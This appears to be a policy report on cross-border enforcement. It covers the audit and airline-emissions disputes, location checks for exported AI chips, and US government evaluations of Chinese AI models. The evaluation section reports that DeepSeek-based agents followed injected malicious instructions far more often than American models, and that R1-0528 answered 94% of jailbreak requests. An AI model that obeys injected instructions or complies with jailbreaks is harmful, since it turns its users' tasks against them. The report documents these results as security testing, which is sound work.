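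The airlines' response was less united. In May the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that more than 1,200 airlines had reported their emissions for 2011. Eight Chinese and two Indian airlines had refused, and they accounted for less than 3% of the emissions covered. American airlines reported under protest. The data were not especially secret, since anyone who knows the aircraft and the route can estimate a flight's fuel consumption. China and India withheld the data because providing them would have acknowledged the EU's right to ask for them.

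China held up approval of orders for dozens of Airbus aircraft, worth more than $10 billion at list prices. In March 2012 Airbus and several European airlines warned the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain that the dispute over airline emissions threatened jobs. Russia could also restrict flights over Siberia, the shortest route from much of Europe to East Asia.

On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the charge for one year on flights between Europe and other countries. It kept the charge on flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines. The climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, said that ICAO's council had made progress three days earlier by setting up a high-level group to work on a global scheme, and that the original rules would return automatically if that effort failed. On 27 November President Barack Obama signed a law allowing the transportation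 secretary to forbid American airlines to comply if that was in the public interest, but no secretary used the power.

ICAO's members agreed in October 2013 to design a scheme within three years, and in October 2016 they adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to compensate for growth in their own emissions above a baseline, which was originally their emissions in 2019 and 2020. Participation was voluntary until 2027, and the scheme applies only to routes between participating states. Each airline measures its fuel use, has an independent verifier check the figures, and reports them to its own government, which passes totals to ICAO. The method resembles Europe's, except that no foreign authority supervises the airline.

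The EU did not reinstate its charge on long-haul flights. But its 2023 legislation extended the exemption only to the end of 2026 and required the Commission to propose charging for departing flights if it judged the UN scheme too weak.

### Why the outcomes differed

China had no partners in the audit dispute. The American board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, and few of their governments had reason to help China win an exemption they lacked. In the airline dispute, most of the world's large aviation powers opposed the EU at once. The United States had designed the audit regime but objected to the airline one, so its complaint that Europe was acting unilaterally cannot have rested on a general principle.

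The United States and Europe also had different amounts to lose from enforcing their rules. A mass delisting would have hurt American shareholders and taken business from the New York exchanges, but Chinese companies would have lost a large source of capital. Several were already preparing to move to Hong Kong, but not all of them could expect to raise money as easily there. Europe's emissions charge was small, and so were the fines for the few airlines that refused to comply. Europe could ban an airline that kept refusing from its airports, but this would have risked bans on European airlines in return and done more damage than the missing permits were worth. China could also retaliate by withholding Airbus orders, which mattered far more to European governments than Chinese airlines' emissions did.

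ICAO gave the EU a respectable way to retreat. The audit dispute had no comparable forum with the power to inspect auditors, although the two regulators could negotiate directly. But ICAO's promise of a global scheme does not fully explain the EU's retreat. In October 2013 the Commission proposed a smaller charge, covering only the part of each flight in European airspace. This would have removed the complaint about regulating other countries' skies, yet China, India and others remained opposed, and a majority at ICAO's assembly that autumn had already declined to endorse regional charges of this kind. European governments dropped this proposal too. The objectors evidently disputed Europe's right to charge their airlines at all without their agreement, and some also wanted lighter obligations for developing countries. Europe still had reason to hold back after ICAO agreed to act, because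 it feared retaliation.

In the audit dispute, China obtained terms that it could present as a concession. Documents passed through its own regulator, its officials attended interviews, and the first inspections took place in Hong Kong. None of this reduced the access that Congress had demanded. The countries that objected to the airline charge won a substantive change, because the global scheme required less of their airlines and let those countries supervise them.

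The two cases differ in several ways, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the outcomes. The evidence for economic pressure is clearest in the audit dispute, because China had rejected much the same demand in 2016, when refusal carried no serious penalty. In 2022 the American demand was no softer, but Chinese companies stood to lose their New York stock listings.

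## Location checks on exported AI chips

American law bars the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, but some reach Chinese buyers through companies in other countries. In March 2026, US prosecutors described an intermediary in South-East Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that about $510 million of this equipment went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the people involved used replica servers to mislead inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

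The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks that exported chips stay out of China. As with the audit law, Congress doesn't need foreign governments' consent, because foreign buyers want the chips that American companies sell. Unlike an audit inspection, which involves reading papers during a visit, a location check may run on the buyer's own machines for as long as the buyer uses them. Most of these buyers are outside China, so the bill would affect both China and other countries excluded from its design, such as Malaysia and Singapore, whose data centres would undergo most of the checks.

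### What the bill requires

Congress has revised the text since 2025. The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Huizenga (2026) offered on 28 June 2026, would give the Commerce Department 210 days from enactment to report on suitable checks, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. After that, every covered chip that an American company exports, or that anyone moves between or within foreign countries, would need a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to show reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the department names.

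A mechanism can be a periodic visit to the buyer's premises to audit or count the chips. It can also be a periodic statement that no chip is missing, made by a company that is headquartered in America or that the department considers reliable. A third option is a location check in which the chip answers a signal, or "ping", from a trusted server. The department may accept other methods that show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and it may require different methods for different regions and companies. Some data centres could therefore satisfy the law through inspections alone, without a tracking device.

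Accounts of the reporting duty differ. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes a bill that would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Huizenga's text leaves the decision to the Commerce Department, whose final rule "may include" a duty to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. Evidence of tampering would count as such a failure. Companies would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which matters because a faulty server could also trigger a report.

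The bill covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres, and only those outside the United States, so it lacks the reciprocity that made inspections easier to accept in the 1980s. Huizenga's text states that it does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware, a remote "kill switch", or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The bill is therefore limited to verification and does not mandate the self-enforcing chips that Baker and colleagues describe. But the wording is weaker than a ban, because it leaves the department's powers under other laws intact. Yearly reviews, starting two years after enactment, could also lead to stronger mechanisms, so a foreign buyer who accepts the first version cannot know what later versions will require.

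An inspector can check for illegal diversion by confirming that a chip is not in China, without learning its address. However, Huizenga's text also lets the department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, and require anyone involved in the chip's design, sale or distribution to supply that information. A government that would accept the narrower check might reasonably object to this record.

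The department must consult companies in the supply chain, technical experts and research organisations, but it is not required to consult foreign governments. It must work out how the rules would apply in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad, and be flexible where those laws require it. It must also report on whether export controls could be loosened for countries where chips carry these mechanisms, which would give a government such as Malaysia's a benefit in return for the checks.

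American industry has had more influence. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) finds that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 has longer deadlines than the May 2025 version, and assumes that industry pressure was the cause. The March version required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the bill required them only to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, so a reluctant department could weaken the requirement by recommending little. The bill also allows the department to waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, harm national security and give too much of the market to foreign chips that the rules don't cover.

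Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also criticises the word "periodic", because predictable inspections give smugglers time to prepare. Critics made a similar complaint about the delay before challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a company renting out computing power has less to hide than a weapons laboratory, so inspections at short notice should harm it less.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

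A ping-based check uses the time a chip takes to answer to limit how far away it can be. In a typical design, a server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

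greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within about 400 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables do not run straight and both machines need time to process the message. A cautious inspector would allow for radio links, in which signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and set the limit at 600 kilometres.

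Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has bought a chip and promised to keep it there. A server in nearby Singapore pings the chip and gets a correctly signed answer in 4 milliseconds. The chip could be in Malaysia, Singapore or part of Indonesia, but not on Hainan, the Chinese island province roughly 2,000 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 20 milliseconds to get there and back through fibre. The Commerce Department can therefore rule out that the chip is in China without the server learning which building it is in.

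If the answer had taken 25 milliseconds, the chip could have been up to 2,500 kilometres away. A circle of that radius includes both Johor and Hainan, so the result would neither clear the buyer nor show wrongdoing. Only a quick reply is good evidence of where a chip is, because congestion or an indirect cable route could delay a reply from a nearby chip. Using several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where their circles overlap.

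The method works best when the chip is far from the country of concern. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. The inspector also has to trust the server's stated position, the secrecy of the chip's key and the software that handles the exchange. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no answer, so someone must decide how long a chip can be silent before that is suspicious. Timing also does not show who is using the chip, a gap that became important in 2026.

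Who runs the server matters a great deal to an excluded party. Huizenga's text uses the term "trusted landmark server" but does not specify who must trust it. A server under joint control, or one that reported only whether a chip had passed, would give an American company or agency less information than one that logged every reply. In US-Soviet arms control, a host could reject a device it was not allowed to open, but the bill gives a foreign data centre no comparable right.

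### Beijing and the H20

In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip it had made for China. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors (hidden means of access) and suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Later that month the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

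On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information, but no test of the chip. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

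A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that Geopolitechs thought most likely to follow, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), would have been negligible for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater danger. In 2023, after a seven-week review, the regulator found that products from Micron, an American memory chip maker, were a security risk. Operators of important infrastructure could no longer buy them, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

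Chinese officials then put pressure on buyers. In August 2025, according to press reports, they discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Cyberspace Administration reportedly told large internet companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In December the Trump administration agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both Chinese pressure and American conditions on the sales may have deterred buyers.

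Reports emerged in July 2026 that senators would add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the response of Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who said that China rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill and that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest. He did not mention tracking or backdoors, the grounds for the summons a year earlier, in the quoted remarks. But he was responding to all three bills together, and the other two threatened China's access to chips and equipment more directly.

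The security fear is reasonable. American politicians had openly proposed that chips report their location, and a government can do little to prove that a complex foreign chip contains no hidden function. Operators of a military data centre may not want an adversary to know that it exists, even if commercial operators may not mind an American company learning which country their data centre is in. The fear of remote shutdown is more serious. Huizenga's bill now includes a statement that it does not direct anyone to require a kill switch, which meets part of the Chinese complaint. But tracking remains, and a later American government could use other powers.

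Chinese officials also had an economic reason to discourage purchases, since they recommended buying Chinese chips as the remedy for the security risk. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The article makes this point against American export limits, but Huawei also benefits in this way if Beijing keeps Nvidia out.

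The buyers that officials tried to influence help to separate the two motives. Fear of tracking or sabotage is a good reason to keep foreign chips out of ministries, the armed forces and essential services, but a weaker reason to keep them out of a company that recommends videos or sells groceries. The security ministry's advice in July 2025 and the reported emphasis on government work in August are both consistent with a security motive. The September instruction to internet companies went much further and looks more like support for Chinese chipmakers. Security could still have played a part, because a country that relies on American chips for ordinary business is exposed if Washington cuts off the supply, as it had done with the H20 months earlier.

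### Nvidia changes course

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia needed to persuade Beijing that its chips contained no trackers and Washington that it should not have to add any. In its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company said that a built-in means of disabling chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (covered in Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 7 August 2025). It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own agencies. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it.

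Nvidia's post was about hardware that somebody else controls. Nvidia accepted software that monitors chips "with the user's knowledge and consent", and said that optional features under the user's control were not backdoors. The post therefore did not rule out all location checks, though a casual reader might have thought it did.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software of this kind, later called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on its servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The readings cover each chip's workload, temperature, power use and faults, and the software versions on the machine. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators can view their chips by site and by machine, and that the software can show where each chip is. The software cannot disable a chip or change how it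 works.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that the software estimates location partly from network delays, as the ping-based check does. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that the timing of signals to Nvidia's servers could indicate which country a chip was in. The software only collects data, and customers can read its open-source code. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that it works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but can cryptographically prove a chip's identity only for the two newer generations. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so the evidence is weaker for many of the chips already abroad.

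The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (interview summarised in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

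Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution about his recollection. His account is plausible, though, because Nvidia was by then already offering software that located chips. The association's point about testing is easier to defend than its point about feasibility. Fleet Intelligence was built to help honest operators manage their machines, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The association also represents companies with fewer resources than Nvidia, and they could find a new requirement harder to meet.

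Nvidia kept its Fleet Intelligence software optional until November 2026. On 6 November Bloomberg reported that new cloud providers in South-East Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings publicity and preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The requirement was Nvidia's own, not a government order. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

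The software is supposed to help customers show where their chips are during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia did not give a starting date or explain how location checks would work in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for customers who fail to comply. By Nvidia's count, the software monitored more than 100,000 data-centre chips, far fewer than the 880,000 that American officials had approved for China alone. Tom's Hardware had reported earlier in November that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software, and it is unclear whether the new requirement changes this.

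Nvidia had announced the software eleven months before it acted in November, so technical progress cannot explain the timing. The political situation had changed much more. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The scandal weakened Nvidia's standing in Congress. A year earlier, with White House support, the company had led the effort that removed another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. Now leaders of both parties favoured restrictions, and three congressional committees wanted to question Huang. He had said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang conceded under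 oath on 1 December that some chips had ended up in China.

Nvidia also had less business in China to lose in a further dispute with the Cyberspace Administration. In August 2026 it said that its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres was near zero. This probably made the change easier, but it does not explain why Nvidia waited another three months. Its customers' need for American export licences under a new rule of 16 November may have influenced the announcement of 30 November, but not the first requirement for South-East Asian partners.

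Fleet Intelligence is partly consistent with Nvidia's post of August 2025, because customers still install the software themselves and it cannot shut down a chip. But the post relied on customers' consent, and a provider that refuses the software may now be unable to get the chips. By acting before Congress does, Nvidia gets a chance to design the check. If the bill becomes law, the Commerce Department will be looking for a feasible mechanism, and software already running on thousands of machines will be an obvious candidate. Nvidia might prefer that to the stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

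### The November rule and South-East Asia

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad. Until November 2026, data centres in Singapore and Malaysia could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent using chips that Nvidia could not sell in China. Location checks would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were allowed to be.

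On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, the rule took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. An earlier report in the same newspaper treated the 90 days as a delay before the rule itself applied.

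The exemption creates unequal obligations within a single country. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, a Singaporean cloud company would face strict licensing, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google, operating in the same city, would not. Singapore's data centres would also have to check who owns their customers, in case a local customer has a Chinese parent company.

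Two Singaporean ministries responded within hours, saying that they were studying the measure "carefully" and talking to American officials about its scope and implementation. They said that they wanted legitimate companies to have "trusted access" to advanced chips, but did not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. In their statement, they did not dispute the US government's right to issue the rule.

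Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 and wanted information from Supermicro, an American server maker. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, was more diplomatic. She said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information and that she did not want to speculate about them, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore's complaint supports asking the United States to share evidence in return, but not asking it to submit to the same checks.

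Malaysia was more openly compliant. In a 25 November interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and that he expected Malaysia and the US to find common ground. A week earlier, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked Washington to clarify the restrictions. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), his ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements.

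Malaysia has a lot to lose from a dispute. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investments it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the American restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

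The Malaysian government is also preparing its own checks. Johari said on 12 November, before the American rule appeared, that the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He later explained that operators would have to declare only chips subject to American export controls, so the United States will determine which chips Malaysian companies must report to their own government. The disclosures will also give Malaysia its own figures to use in answering American accusations. When the United States blacklisted three companies that it described as Malaysian, the Malaysian government replied that only two of them were Malaysian.

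Collecting the data may be difficult. Royce Tan, a Malaysian analyst, said that most operators had promised their customers confidentiality. Some only provide the building and power for other companies' machines and may not know who ultimately uses the computing capacity. He recommended a confidential reporting system, which would protect commercial secrets much as managed access does.

Singapore and Malaysia were responding to the licence rule, and their statements came before Nvidia made its software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. There is less evidence of how cloud providers see the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with an Asian hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" and risked "vilifying an entire region". His company would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get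 approval for chips. He sells to the data centres that would have to run the software, so their view may be less favourable.

These responses were much milder than the joint declaration and threats of retaliation that met the European charge on airlines. Singapore and Malaysia responded separately, and both depend on American chips for an industry they want to expand. Chinese chips might eventually become an alternative, but in November 2026 both governments were trying to keep their access to American chips.

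### The bill on 3 December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 3 December 2026. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the annual defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke 2026). Leaders of both chambers then agreed to attach the three chip bills to the combined text. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the plan required, approved it on 3 December, shortly before he opened a public hearing with Huang.

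Eastland's sources said the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and the combined text could appear that week. Both chambers still had to pass it and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), thought Trump would sign because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

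If the final text keeps the deadlines in Huizenga's version and becomes law in December, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to issue its rule. It will have to seek public comments on the draft. Foreign governments and data centre operators could then formally argue about who runs the servers, what the American register records and when an inspection can replace a tracker.

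## American tests of Chinese AI models

A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, cannot stop a foreign government from testing it, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, this way in 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They did not use Z.ai's online service, where the company could have closed their account.

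The testers enter nobody's territory and see only what the company has already made public, which removes two objections that mattered in earlier cases. A Chinese developer can still object to who chose the tests, which American models CAISI used for comparison, and what the US government does with the results. Unlike arms inspections, the tests do not check whether a promise was kept. A company whose model scores low has breached no agreement, but it may lose customers, and the score may give a government grounds for a ban.

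### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI chose the tests and built some of them with universities and other federal agencies. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

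The gap in capability varied by subject. In scores CAISI published that December, V3.1 got 89% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and GPT-5 got 90%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 got 40% and GPT-5 got 74%. CAISI also found that an American model could match V3.1's performance at a 35% lower cost on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini.

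The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, would follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into the material they were working on. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed them 12 times as often on average as agents based on leading American models. On a test of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models on Chinese history and politics, using 190 questions according to iHLS, a security news site. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did.

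Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department was therefore promoting the products that did best in its own test. He called the test an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the word "adversary". The research on reactive devaluation suggests that such language would make even accurate scores less credible in China.

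### How CAISI measures the gap

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest model, was about eight months behind the best American models. The calculation treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It converts the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To estimate the lag in months, CAISI looks for when American models were at V4 Pro's level. It matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

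By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly over which tests to count. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Private tests are better evidence of general ability because a developer cannot train on them, deliberately or by accident. But DeepSeek cannot examine them for mistakes or bias either. Arms inspectors may not bring a similar "black box" to a site. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to show that it was running the model correctly. Neither step lets an outsider check PortBench, but a neutral body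 could check it without publishing the questions.

Some of CAISI's later findings favoured Chinese companies, which is evidence that it was not simply biased against them. V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI set it to work on exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

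### Disputed comparisons

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. One test, ExploitBench, asks a model to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. The gap depends heavily on which American models were chosen for comparison, but Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name them.

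In its GLM-5.2 report that month, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 41% on the same benchmark and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 38%. K3 looks close to those two models, which were both already publicly available. The comparison is rough, because the test conditions may have changed between the reports (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other). The institutes' statement that K3 was well below the strongest American models is still correct, but a reader who wants to know how K3 compares with other models on the market needs to know which American models they meant.

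*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also describes a simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was based only on ExploitBench.

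The treatment of safeguards is also open to criticism. When CAISI measured capability in 2026, it used versions of the leading American models without the extra filters their developers normally add. When it measured safeguards, it used the publicly sold versions, with the filters on. It ran Chinese models without added filters both times, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. Each choice is reasonable, since the first test measures the most a model can do and the second measures what an ordinary user can get out of it. But the two tests used different versions of the American models, so quoting the results together makes those models look both more capable and safer than any single version is. CAISI warns that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security.

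CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, noted that the September 2025 evaluation left out newer versions of DeepSeek's models. The political test measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, so it cannot show whether American models favour their own government's views. According to CAISI, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English.

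### What the companies said

The tested companies have published claims about their models that conflict with some of CAISI's findings, but these claims are not replies to CAISI. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, in a general document on its training methods, says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and admits that its models can produce false information. These statements do not show whether either company accepts the American results, and silence would not show it either, because the tests go ahead whatever the company says.

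One of the July findings was that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. In October 2026, Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and explained how it had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls this account frank. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training, and the finished model solved 81% of the problems on one hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot said it wanted to limit malicious use. The timing is consistent with a response to the test but does not show that the test caused the change.

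The reduction was modest. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that K3.1 Pro was still only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark. Moonshot published the weights in early November, although keeping them private would have made the model harder to test.

American officials can read almost any result as a reason for concern. Lutnick treated DeepSeek's low scores as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that even though evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind, people in Washington kept saying China was catching up and wondered what the benchmarks had missed. A Chinese developer therefore has little to gain politically from helping CAISI, though a good result on cost or security could still win it customers.

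### The distillation dispute

When a Chinese model scores well, American officials and companies often attribute the result to distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can cost much less than developing the same ability from scratch.

In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities, in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "malicious and targeted" distillation, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China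 closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports. Several leading Chinese developers reject the claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

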